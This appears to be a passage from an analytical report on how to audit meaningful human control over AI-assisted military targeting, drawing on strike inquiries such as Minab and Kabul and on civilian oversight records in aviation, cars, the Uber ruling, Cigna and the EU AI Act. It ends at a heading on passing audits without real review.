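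Former staff describe the cuts to the programme as closer to abolition. SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* summarises ProPublica's reporting that the programme originally had about 200 staff and lost around 90% of them. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, cut its team from ten people to one and later refilled a handful of posts. Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that the Pentagon may now restore part of the programme.

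The cuts affect the evidence as well as the prevention of harm. Al Jazeera's *تقرير داخلي للبنتاغون*, which relays an article in The Intercept, reports that the department stopped funding a platform for tracking civilian harm and that US Southern Command no longer had a way to receive reports of casualties. Such a command could record no credible cases for a year without having reviewed a single strike. The Pentagon has acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, but CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that the count leaves out attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the department has also developed an AI assistant to speed up the work of its reduced staff. If the assistant summarises the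 databases that misled the people who approved a strike, it may repeat their mistake.

### What a target file lets a reviewer test

For a planned attack, an investigator would start with the target file. Formats differ between armed forces, but a full file usually contains most of the following.

| Part of the file | What a reviewer can test |
|---|---|
| The site's identity and military function, with sources | Whether the label was true, and who last confirmed it |
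| Dated images | Whether signs of civilian use were visible |
| Result of a search of the no-strike list | Whether anyone searched for the right place |
| Estimate of civilian deaths | Which hour and how many occupants the analyst assumed |
| Weapon and aim point | Whether another choice would have spared people nearby |
| Legal advice and approval | What the lawyer and the commander had in front of them |

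A line such as "no civilians known to be present" can mean that an analyst searched and found none, or that nobody searched. Reviewers cannot tell which from the file alone, but they sometimes can from a log of searches and opened images. They can also compare the file with material that existed elsewhere at the time. If a public satellite image showed a playground that the file did not mention, either the analyst missed it or nobody looked.

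Attacks on targets that appear suddenly leave much less documentation, because people make the main judgements while watching live video or talking by radio. The three attacks below were of this kind. The people involved looked at their targets, in one case for hours, and were still wrong about them.

### Kunduz, Kabul and the aid convoy

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), and killed 42 people. Centcom published a redacted inquiry in April 2016. The aircraft had taken off more than an hour early, without a normal briefing or the no-strike list in its computers, and its data link had then failed. Its intended target was a nearby government building that the Taliban had taken. The crew moved away from a suspected missile, and from their new position the coordinates pointed their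 sensors at an open field. They searched for a building that fitted the spoken description and settled on the hospital. When the aircraft came closer, the same coordinates pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept the hospital as their target.

A minute before firing, the aircrew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, which did have the no-strike list. Nobody there noticed the match. A computer could have checked the coordinates against the list at once, so more automation would have helped the people in charge. MSF telephoned about 12 minutes into the attack, which lasted roughly half an hour. Centcom disciplined 16 people administratively. Its inquiry found that some had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but Centcom did not consider the attack a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

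On 29 August 2021, American forces in Kabul were looking for a white Toyota Corolla that they expected a suicide bomber to use. Three days earlier, another bomber had killed 13 American service members at the airport. The forces followed a white Corolla for about eight hours and destroyed it with a missile. The strike killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group, and nine members of his family, including seven children. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff at first called it a "righteous strike". The Pentagon admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after the New York Times had traced Ahmadi's day and shown that the apparent explosives were probably water containers.

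Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led the inquiry and found no violation of law. He blamed errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes). Once the strike team believed the car was a suspected bomber's, each of Ahmadi's ordinary errands seemed to confirm it. Video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, though Said thought the child was easy to miss. He recommended putting someone in the strike cell whose job is to argue against the identification. No one was punished. An auditor who judged human control by decision time would have rated this attack highly, because the team had watched the car for eight hours.

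An Israeli drone crew made a similar mistake on 1 April 2024, when it killed seven workers from the charity World Central Kitchen in Gaza. The charity had given the army its convoy's plans, but the plans had not reached the people controlling the strike. The crew had seen a gunman on an aid truck and concluded that Hamas fighters were in the cars that left the warehouse afterwards. According to the Israeli inquiry, the crew also probably mistook a bag for a gun. The cars had the charity's logo on their roofs, but the crew could not see it through the drone's camera at night. The crew hit one car, then a second that survivors had moved into, then a third, within a few minutes.

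The Israeli military dismissed two officers and reprimanded three commanders within days. Australia, which had lost one of its citizens, appointed Mark Binskin, a former head of its armed forces, to review the Israeli response. He visited Israel, watched the drone footage and concluded in August 2024 that the army had not knowingly attacked the charity. He attributed the deaths to serious failures to follow procedure, mistaken identification and errors in decision-making, probably made worse by confusion over the convoy's local armed guards. His review is useful because it gave an experienced foreign officer's assessment of Israel's explanation. But he depended on Israel for access and was asked only to assess an existing inquiry.

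Binskin's points about procedure and identification need separate remedies. Passing the convoy's plans to the crew would have corrected their information, but not their habit of treating each new sight as confirmation of what they already believed. That habit could mislead the same crew the next time a plan failed to arrive. The second and third shots each gave somebody a chance to ask whether people fleeing a burning car were behaving like fighters. Three logged approvals would look like three checks, although all of them rested on the same belief.

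### The school at Minab

American missiles struck Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. The attack started from a prepared target. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so almost everything known about the decisions comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters, but the satellite images and the United Nations findings are public.

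In September 2026, Bloomberg published the fullest account, based on more than two dozen current and former officials, and the Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* summarizes it. American databases had for years listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show that by about 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the military compound. Images from the following year show bright paint, a football pitch and markings for children's activities. An American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but the note went into a system not connected to the main targeting database, which kept the old label.

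Hindustan Times reports, from the same account, that the order for an overwhelming opening assault then shortened the time for finalising targets. Bloomberg reported that target preparation had shrunk from hours to minutes and that no civilian harm team had reviewed this target. Human Rights Watch (2026) says American forces had built up safeguards of this kind in recent years: several intelligence sources, advice from teams on civilians in the area, and confirmation that a target is lawful before anyone approves the strike.

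In the Minab school attack, Maven brought together intelligence and, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* recounts, helped to generate and rank targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, has said that humans kept the final authority, and the available reporting does not contradict him. But officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff had expected Maven to flag old or contradictory intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for detecting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame.

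Both accounts can be true. The software may have done everything in its contract while people relied on it for a crucial check that it was not doing. Human approval would then not have supplied the missing check, because the person approving assumed the software had already done it. A test seeded with a base whose label was ten years old could have exposed this before the war. One of Bloomberg's sources said that Palantir built tools after the attack to re-examine intelligence and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed.

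CNN's sources, by contrast, said the targeting databases did carry warnings that some records were out of date, and that senior commanders approved the targets anyway. Two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason, and one said "it was obviously old info." Analysts had updated mobile and more dangerous targets first and left fixed sites until last, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026).

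If commanders saw a warning and went ahead, they exercised judgement and accepted a risk to whoever was in the building. If staff assumed that Maven would have warned them, they did not know that there was a risk to accept. Both may have happened, to different people. To find out, investigators would need a record of which screens showed the warning, who opened them, and whether it applied to the school's own entry or the whole list. A warning on one record in a hundred stands out, but people soon stop noticing one that appears on most of the list. In that case, commanders would have needed a way to tell an outdated entry for a bridge from an outdated entry for a compound with a school in it.

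The New York Times reported that targeting officials had used satellite pictures about seven years old that did not show the school. Pictures of that age would date from about 2019 and should have shown the walls, the paint and the pitch, which commercial satellites had all recorded by 2018. Either the pictures were older than reported and the officials lacked the information they needed, or the school was visible and nobody recognised it. People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told the newspaper in March that it was still unclear who had failed to verify the data (*US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*).

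Reports also differ on how many people died. Airwars (2026) counts deaths independently of both governments, while Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* gives two Iranian figures.

| Source | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, as Cohen reports | 182 | 168 |
| Tehran Times | 168 | Not stated |
| Prosecutor in Minab | 156 | 120 |
| Airwars | At least 157 | "The vast majority" |
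| Bloomberg | More than 150 | At least 123 |

The figure 168 appears once as a count of children and once as a count of everyone, so the highest total may come from a misreading. The other estimates are close together. Accounts also differ on the number of missiles. Officials cited by Bloomberg mention two Tomahawks, while Just Security describes three missiles hitting the compound in quick succession.

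In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in another strike the same day at Lamerd, where 22 people died. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The finding is not binding, and Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that the United States denies it. The mission could establish what stood on the site and what hit it, but it had no access to the target file or the people who approved it.

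### An inquiry without a published result

Within a week, the first two phases of the Pentagon's damage assessment pointed to American responsibility for the strike, according to Cohen's sources. An officer from outside Centcom then led a formal inquiry that was to include interviews with everyone from the planners to those who fired, as OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported in March. Lawmakers say he submitted an initial report in April.

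Centcom kept the report and, by early July, nobody had ordered the third phase of the assessment. A US official told CNN that the formal inquiry was meant to replace the third phase, and that the failures went back years and needed more study. CNN's other sources said that both reviews could have gone ahead together, and that Centcom had given only a handful of officers access to the interviews while commanders were still attacking Iran. If that is right, the people approving new targets could not learn from the mistake. The sources also suggested a motive for not ordering the third phase. A third-phase assessment in 2025 had contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites, and the head of the agency that wrote it later lost his job.

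By October, officials described the report as all but complete. Advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth still intended to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest, though the timing was not final, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A House bill would require the Pentagon to send the final report to a committee within 30 days of its completion. The department can avoid that deadline by continuing to call the investigation unfinished, which would be harder to do if the 30 days were replaced by a period counted from the date of the attack.

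### How often internal inquiries get it wrong

Most reports of harm never lead to an inquiry as large as the one into Minab. In December 2021 the journalist Azmat Khan published *The Civilian Casualty Files* in the New York Times, based on 1,311 of the Pentagon's own assessments from the air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible, about one in six. Khan found only one assessment in which investigators had visited the site and two in which they had interviewed witnesses or survivors. The lack of visits and interviews is more telling than the share of reports judged credible, which does not prove bias by itself, since some reports may have been duplicates or concerned other air forces.

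Staff mostly relied on aerial video, which cannot show people indoors. They sometimes rejected a report because the footage showed no civilians, but the footage would look the same whether a house was empty or a family was asleep inside. Khan visited about a hundred sites. The military's papers mentioned children in 27% of the credible cases, while she found that children had died or been injured in 62% of those she visited. Her sites were not a random sample, so the true gap may be smaller, but it is too large to dismiss.

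One of the files that Khan obtained concerns a 2015 strike in Ramadi. Before the strike, observers saw a man dragging an "unknown heavy object" into a fighting position. The later review identified the object as a child, who died in the attack. The observers had been watching the right place at the right time and had honestly logged what they thought they saw, but they interpreted the shape as equipment because they thought of the building as a military position. None of the files recorded a finding of wrongdoing or a punishment.

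The research organisation RAND reached a compatible conclusion in *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (2022), a review ordered by Congress. It found that intelligence work focused on the enemy and too little on civilians, that commands assessed reports of civilian harm inconsistently, and that staff often lacked the training or support to assess them well. RAND had access to officials, while Khan had documents that her newspaper obtained partly by suing the government, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either account alone.

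An assessor should give much more weight to an internal inquiry's admission that the military killed civilians than to its finding that an allegation is "not credible". The admission is probably reliable because it goes against the military's own interest. A "not credible" finding is particularly weak if nobody visited the site.

### Do they test judgement or procedure?

Investigators can test procedure more easily than judgement, because they can compare actions with a written rule. The Kunduz crew did not have a no-strike list on board, and the convoy's plans never reached the Israeli crew. A reviewer can verify such failures from documents, and an order can fix them. Said's inquiry also examined how the Kabul team had interpreted what they saw, and found that they had complied with the law but judged badly. An inquiry limited to procedure would have had little to report about the central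 mistake.

The type of inquiry can limit what investigators find. After an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March 2026, an Army investigation recommended no discipline. IBTimes UK's *Army Inquiry Recommends No Disciplinary Action Over US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait* reports that the investigation looked only at the facts and circumstances, and that identifying misconduct would have required a different kind of inquiry. A reader who saw only "no disciplinary action" could easily mistake it for a verdict on the commanders' judgement, which the investigation had not assessed.

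Knowing the result distorts the assessment too. In experiments that the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published in 1988, people rated the same decision as worse when it had turned out badly. An investigating officer who knows that children died will see warnings in a file that looked ordinary at the time. Loyalty to colleagues may make the officer more lenient, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

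A blind review of the same file by other analysts avoids hindsight bias, especially if an examiner mixes in files from well-founded attacks so that the analysts can't guess which one went wrong. This would have been simple for Minab, where the decision rested largely on stored data. It is harder for Kabul, because analysts would have to watch eight hours of video after receiving the same warnings about a white Corolla.

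### The approvals that nobody reviews

All of these inquiries began because civilians died and someone found out. Careless approvals of valid targets do not trigger a review. This selection bias affects any estimate of human control based on failures. A hypothetical military force can be used to show how large the effect can be.

Suppose software makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 2% are wrong. Reviewers examine half of the recommendations carefully and catch 80% of the errors in that half. They approve the other half without looking. For simplicity, assume nobody rejects a valid target by mistake.

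| | Examined carefully | Approved without looking |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Valid targets attacked | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| Wrong targets attacked | 20 | 100 |

If investigators discover and study all 120 wrongful attacks, they will find that 83% followed a careless approval, although only half of all approvals were careless. But they will have examined only 100 of the 5,000 careless approvals, leaving 98% unexamined. If better software reduced the share of wrong recommendations to 0.2%, the same carelessness would produce ten wrongful attacks, and 99.8% of the careless approvals would go unexamined. The force's record would improve even though its reviewers checked no more carefully than before.

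Investigators don't discover every wrongful attack. Kabul was full of journalists in August 2021, and Ahmadi's relatives and employer could speak to them. If the strike had happened in a remote village, the military might still have him on record as a bomber and cite the eight hours of surveillance as an example of patience.

Studying only failures also makes it hard to identify causes. Suppose the Minab inquiry confirms that commanders passed over a warning about old data. To judge whether ignoring such warnings kills civilians, investigators would also need to know how often commanders did the same with the more than 1,000 other targets they struck that day. If they overrode 400 warnings and one strike hit a school, the override was a gamble that usually succeeded, and an army may defend it as such. If they overrode three, it was an exceptional decision that somebody ought to remember and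 explain. The Pentagon could check what stood at every opening-day target that had such a warning.

The general remedy is to review a random sample of approvals, whatever the weapon hit. A sample of 300 would estimate the share of careless approvals to within about six percentage points, provided the reviewers could recognise carelessness. To do that, they would need records of what each person opened and for how long, and preferably an independent judgement of the same file. The review should also cover refusals and cancelled strikes, because an attack that someone stopped causes no harm to investigate. At three hours a file, 300 files would take 900 hours, or more than five months of full-time work for one person. Centcom's civilian harm team had only one person left after the first cuts.

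## How do civilian industries record and audit human oversight?

Airlines review ordinary flights as well as crashes. Carmakers, employers and health insurers sometimes have to show that a person was in charge of a machine or checked its output. Armed forces could copy some of these industries' methods, and the industries' failures show which kinds of proof to distrust.

### Aircraft

An airliner carries two recorders. The flight data recorder keeps at least the last 25 hours of measurements such as speed, altitude, control movements and whether the autopilot was on. The cockpit voice recorder keeps conversations and other sounds, but on many aircraft it keeps only the last two hours. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the crew landed safely, but nobody switched off the voice recorder in time and it overwrote the conversation. An engagement record could be overwritten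 in the same way, so the system should lock the file automatically after an attack.

Even an intact recording can omit what the pilot saw. Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people, after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The data showed that a pilot kept the nose up while a stall warning sounded for 54 seconds. But the recorder did not store the speed on the right-hand display, the one in front of him, so investigators could not be sure what he had been reacting to. They recommended filming the instrument panel, which pilots' unions have long opposed. In the Vincennes inquiry, the Navy likewise could not recover what the captain's display had shown.

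International rules also require airlines to analyse data from ordinary flights of their larger aeroplanes. Software checks whether flights stayed within set limits, such as a maximum speed close to the runway on approach. At many airlines only a "gatekeeper", often a pilot the union trusts, can find out who was flying and ask them what happened. Pilots accept the monitoring partly because airlines promise not to punish them for what it reveals, except in serious cases. In April 2014 ICAO, the United Nations agency for air transport, set up a group of experts to work on protecting recordings in routine operations as well as after accidents.

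An auditor can use such data to learn how often crews break a limit, how fast they react to automatic warnings and whether new training made a difference. The US Air Force analyses some of its ordinary flights this way, so the method can work in an armed force. A targeting command could apply it to approvals. Software would flag every case in which the analyst never opened the latest image, and a gatekeeper would ask why.

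Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, separates finding the causes of a crash from assigning blame. *ICAO provisions on the protection of accident/incident investigation records* (Desjardin, 2020) quotes the annex's rule that the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent further accidents. The investigators must be independent of the state's aviation authorities and of anyone else who could interfere. An older ICAO text of the annex reserves witness statements, cockpit voice recordings and medical information for the investigation. Judicial authorities can release them only if they decide that disclosure outweighs the harm to this and future investigations.

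Other states have less access to the investigation. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that a state that lost citizens may send an expert, who can visit the site, see the facts that the lead state releases and receive the final report. Canada had these rights after Flight 752, but Iran, as the lead state, decided what to release.

Annex 13 covers only civil aircraft, but the US Air Force also separates safety inquiries from legal ones. After a serious crash it normally convenes a safety board, whose witness statements stay confidential, and a legal board, whose report it publishes. An army could do the same after a wrongful attack, but the safety inquiry could not replace a criminal one, because states have a duty to investigate suspected war crimes. Both inquiries should receive the logs and screen recordings, and only confidential statements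 should stay with the safety board. An analyst could then tell the safety board about approving a target without looking. The analyst would probably not admit this to anyone without that protection, though families may reasonably object that a court needs the admission.

### Cars

A car's event data recorder covers a much shorter period. It continuously overwrites data in temporary memory until a crash, then typically saves about the last five seconds of speed, braking and similar measurements. In the EU, national authorities may use anonymized data from these recorders for accident research. In the United States, the data belong to the car's owner, but a court can order their release.

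The European specification, published on EUR-Lex, requires the recorder to store sensor failures. An attack log should follow the same rule. This would help investigators distinguish a crew that ignored a no-strike list from one whose data link failed before the list arrived, as happened at Kunduz.

UN Regulation 157 requires cars with automated lane keeping to carry a separate recorder, because crash data do not necessarily show whether the driver or the car was steering. UNECE, the UN body that writes international vehicle rules, describes the lane-keeping system as being in primary control of the car while it is active. The original version of the regulation allowed the system to operate only up to 60 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists where a barrier separates oncoming traffic. The recorder stores the times at which the system switched on or off, asked the driver to take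 over, made an emergency manoeuvre or developed a serious fault. It also stores whether the driver overrode the system by steering, braking or accelerating. A UNECE working party agreed that the recorder's main purpose was to monitor safety and identify when the system was in control. Others can use the data to settle liability as a secondary purpose.

An auditor can tell from these entries who had control at each moment, but not whether the driver had a real chance to prevent a crash. Suppose the car signals the driver to take over at 08:15:02, the driver grabs the wheel at 08:15:09 and the car hits a lorry at 08:15:10. The log would show a human in control at impact, even though the driver had been steering for only one second.

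In 2022 the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, analysed 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot had disengaged less than a second before impact. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so the drivers were responsible throughout, but an investigator who read only the last log entry would miss that Autopilot had been controlling the car until just before the crash.

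A weapon with an automatic mode could carry the same kind of recorder. It should log each change of mode, each request for a human decision and, most importantly, how much time remained to respond when the request appeared. An empty log can't show whether a supervisor was attentive, so Regulation 157 also requires the car to check that the driver is present and responsive. However, drivers have fooled such monitors in other cars.

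The arrangements for access to recorded data would be easier to apply to weapons. Under the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, a manufacturer must explain how to download the recorder's data and how long the car keeps them. Defence ministries could demand the same from suppliers before accepting a weapon, which is much easier than extracting data from an unfamiliar system after an attack. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) describes work on a recorder for more highly automated vehicles, whose dataset is meant for both safety monitoring and incident investigation.

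### The drivers whom Uber dismissed

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing". A company can't avoid this rule by adding a token human, because European guidance requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision (Metikoš, 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*).

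The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test on 4 April 2023 to four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said that software had flagged the drivers using dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team had then made the final decision. A lower court had accepted that people reviewed the cases. The appeal court overturned that finding, according to Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer.

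The evidence appears in a law firm's summary (BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*), a statement from the group that brought the case (Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU*, 2023) and WageIndicator's *April 2023*. WageIndicator's account of the outcome contradicts the others and may describe the lower court's ruling. The right-hand column of the table gives the nearest equivalent in an attack.

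| Evidence | How the court treated it | Equivalent in an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols that told staff to look beyond the software's output | Insufficient, because Uber did not explain how staff had influenced the decisions | Directives and rules of engagement |
| Qualifications of the risk team in Kraków | Uber had not made them clear | Analysts' training and experience |
| Contact with three of the drivers | The court saw no evidence of any | Usually impossible before a strike |
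| Other cases in which a conversation with a driver settled the outcome | No examples or numbers emerged | Cases in which an analyst's check changed the outcome |
| An interview with the fourth driver | Made real human involvement plausible, so this driver lost | New information that an analyst sought before approving |

For the other three drivers, the court found that the human involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber lost because it could not show that the staff in Kraków had done more than confirm the software's result. The court did not establish what the staff had done.

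This burden of proof is the most useful part of the judgment for controlling weapons. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) calls it "almost impossible" to prove from outside that a human made a decision, and a victim's family has even less access than a dismissed driver. If the army had to supply the evidence, the family would not need to prove that nobody examined the target. The Israeli military has said that its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. That statement would not meet the Amsterdam standard, because it resembles Uber's protocols.

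The interview is weaker evidence of human oversight than the judgment might suggest. A company can interview a driver and still follow the software, and a company that wanted to pass the test could telephone every driver. An auditor should ask how often the interviews changed the result.

The drivers also wanted to know how the software worked. Uber replied that disclosure would reveal trade secrets and help people evade its fraud checks, but the court ruled that this could not justify withholding everything. In linked judgments that day, it required companies to disclose the factors behind a decision and their general weight. Metikoš criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. Under this rule, those affected may have no such right if a person makes the final decision but relies heavily on an algorithm. A company with a convincing token reviewer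 can therefore avoid both the restriction on automated decisions and the duty to explain them. A weapons treaty would create the same incentive to use token reviewers if its duties applied only when no human approved the attack.

The EU's highest court made this avoidance harder in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, which ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By analogy, an inspector would examine how Lavender produced its ratings, even though an officer approved each name.

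British law now relies more on people objecting to automated decisions after they are made. On 5 February 2026, new provisions replaced Britain's general ban on such decisions with a more permissive system of safeguards, Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The regulator calls the result a "right of challenge", according to Inside Privacy. Such a right may help a rejected job applicant, but someone killed by a missile cannot use it.

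The British safeguards apply when a decision has no "meaningful human involvement". *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that the phrase is so vague that a company could avoid the safeguards with a perfunctory review. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, opened a consultation on the new test with *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). In a draft impact assessment that May, the ICO (2026) reported evidence that organisations were implementing human involvement inconsistently. According to Chambers, a legal publisher, employers must ensure that a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. Someone with only nominal control could meet both requirements.

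### Refusing a claim in 1.2 seconds

In 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, and The Capitol Forum described how doctors at the health insurer Cigna refused to pay for tests and treatments. A program called PXDX checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses for the procedure. If it wasn't, a company doctor signed the refusal. Internal documents showed that doctors refused over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50 refusals at a time.

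Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also said it was "incorrect" that doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give more detail. The company added that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care.

The 1.2-second average comes from company records of many decisions, so it is stronger evidence than the 20-second estimate from Gaza. But how the software worked matters more than the average. Former employees said the doctors signed decisions in batches without seeing patient records, and no amount of time would let a doctor judge whether a patient needed a test without information about that patient. An auditor of targeting software should therefore check whether it allows batch approvals and whether reviewers can approve a target without opening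 its file.

Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many PXDX cases they had cleared. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. If a targeting unit keeps similar scorecards, an auditor should ask for them, because they show what superiors chose to measure.

Few of these refusals were reviewed again. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. PBS reports that customers appealed about 0.2% of the more than 49 million refusals that American insurers issued in 2021. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, was one of the few patients who appealed, after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 test for vitamin D deficiency. Another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although he needed a test to discover one. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his records and decided that the test had been necessary.

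A targeting command should therefore not treat a low number of complaints as evidence of accuracy, and it should be cautious about relying on a second signature from the same office.

Insurers answer to state regulators and courts. Maryland's regulator told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would find it hard to comply with state law. The Hospitalist reports that patients sued Cigna in California in 2023, accusing it of failing to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed, assuming for that ruling that the allegations were true.

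### When doctors overrule the software

Prescription software can warn a doctor that a patient has an allergy or weak kidneys, and the doctor can dismiss the warning. In a 2006 review of earlier studies, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

In 2014 Karen Nanji and colleagues counted 157,483 alerts in American outpatient care and reviewed patients' records for a sample of the overrides to judge how often overriding the alert was appropriate.

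| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |
| All types | 53% | 53% |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts almost equally often, but most of the allergy overrides were appropriate and most of the kidney overrides were not. In a 2018 study of intensive care, Adrian Wong and colleagues judged 82% of 2,448 overrides appropriate. Actual or potential harm from drugs was about six times as common after inappropriate overrides as after appropriate ones.

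An army that reviewed a random sample of its approvals and refusals should likewise report the results separately for each type of target. Its reviewers would find it harder than medical reviewers do to tell which decisions were right. A patient's later test results may show whether an override was safe, but a strike can destroy the evidence of who was in a building.

### The European AI Act

The EU's AI Act combines several of these ideas in a law for "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, credit and some police work. Its main provisions on records and oversight are these:

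- **Article 12** requires systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that others can trace how they worked and spot risks.
- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.
- **Article 19** requires providers to keep the logs under their control for an appropriate period of at least six months.
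- **Article 26** requires organisations that use a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They too must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

Authorities can demand the logs. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* points out that Article 22 of the GDPR depends on whether a human was involved in the decision, while Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight to be effective. Someone who can intervene without approving every case may therefore protect people better than someone who signs off on every one.

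The strictest rules cover systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. The log must include when someone used the system, which database it searched, the input that produced a match and who verified the result. At least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities. A weapons inspector would want similar information about how a human target was identified.

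Six months is too short for military inquiries, though, and the one into the Minab attack has already taken longer.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law has delayed them until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for some systems, mainly AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Regulators have therefore not yet had to decide in practice what counts as effective oversight under Article 14.

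The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same recognition software to an army and a police force, the rules can apply to the police version. The army could then buy a product with suitable logging built in, but the Act would not require it to switch the logging on.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Aircraft and hospital software rarely face an opponent who studies the checks and tries to defeat them. People did try to evade Uber's fraud detection, but an enemy army can jam sensors, plant false signals and hide among civilians. It can also change its methods once it learns what reviewers look for. A drug's effects on weak kidneys stay much the same over time, but a reviewer's accuracy last month is a poor guide to their accuracy today if the enemy has since changed its methods.

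Secrecy is also harder to overcome for an army than for a company. Uber could disclose the main factors behind a decision without giving away its whole system. An army that told a family which signal had led it to a house might reveal an informant or a way of intercepting calls. Inspectors could examine such evidence under a duty of confidence, but the family would have to trust their conclusion.

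Airlines also have many comparable cases. An airline with 1,000 landings a day makes 365,000 a year, so it can detect a small rise in bad approaches. Suppose an army carries out 40 attacks of one type in a year, and its analysts misidentify the target in 10% of them. The army would expect four errors, but anything from one to eight would be unsurprising, so a doubling of the error rate could easily go unnoticed. The comparison with airlines works better when analysts are checking software labels, because they may handle hundreds a day.

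Civil regulators can also act on what they find. An aviation authority can ground an airline, and a vehicle authority can refuse to approve a car. Courts can order a company to disclose records. Armed forces, by contrast, usually hold the logs themselves, employ the experts who can interpret them and have the power to suspend the system.

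## How can the measures be met without real control?

An armed force that keeps its own logs and knows which numbers an auditor will look at can produce good numbers without changing how its analysts work. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once an authority uses it to control people. The popular version, Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, argued soon afterwards that the more a number counts in decisions, the more pressure people feel to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the work it is meant to measure.

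Suppose half of a unit's reviews are careful, and analysts can attach a note explaining why they approved a target. At first notes are optional and it is mostly the careful analysts who write them, so a note is some evidence of human control. Then headquarters requires a note for every approval, and having a note no longer distinguishes a careful review from a careless one.

| | Notes optional | Notes required |
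|---|---|---|
| Careful reviews with a note | 60% | 99% |
| Careless reviews with a note | 5% | 95% |
| Chance that a review with a note was careful | 92% | 51% |
| Chance that a review without a note was careful | 30% | 17% |

Once everyone has to write a note, having one proves almost nothing. A missing note becomes stronger evidence of neglect than before, but few notes are missing.

### How to pass without looking

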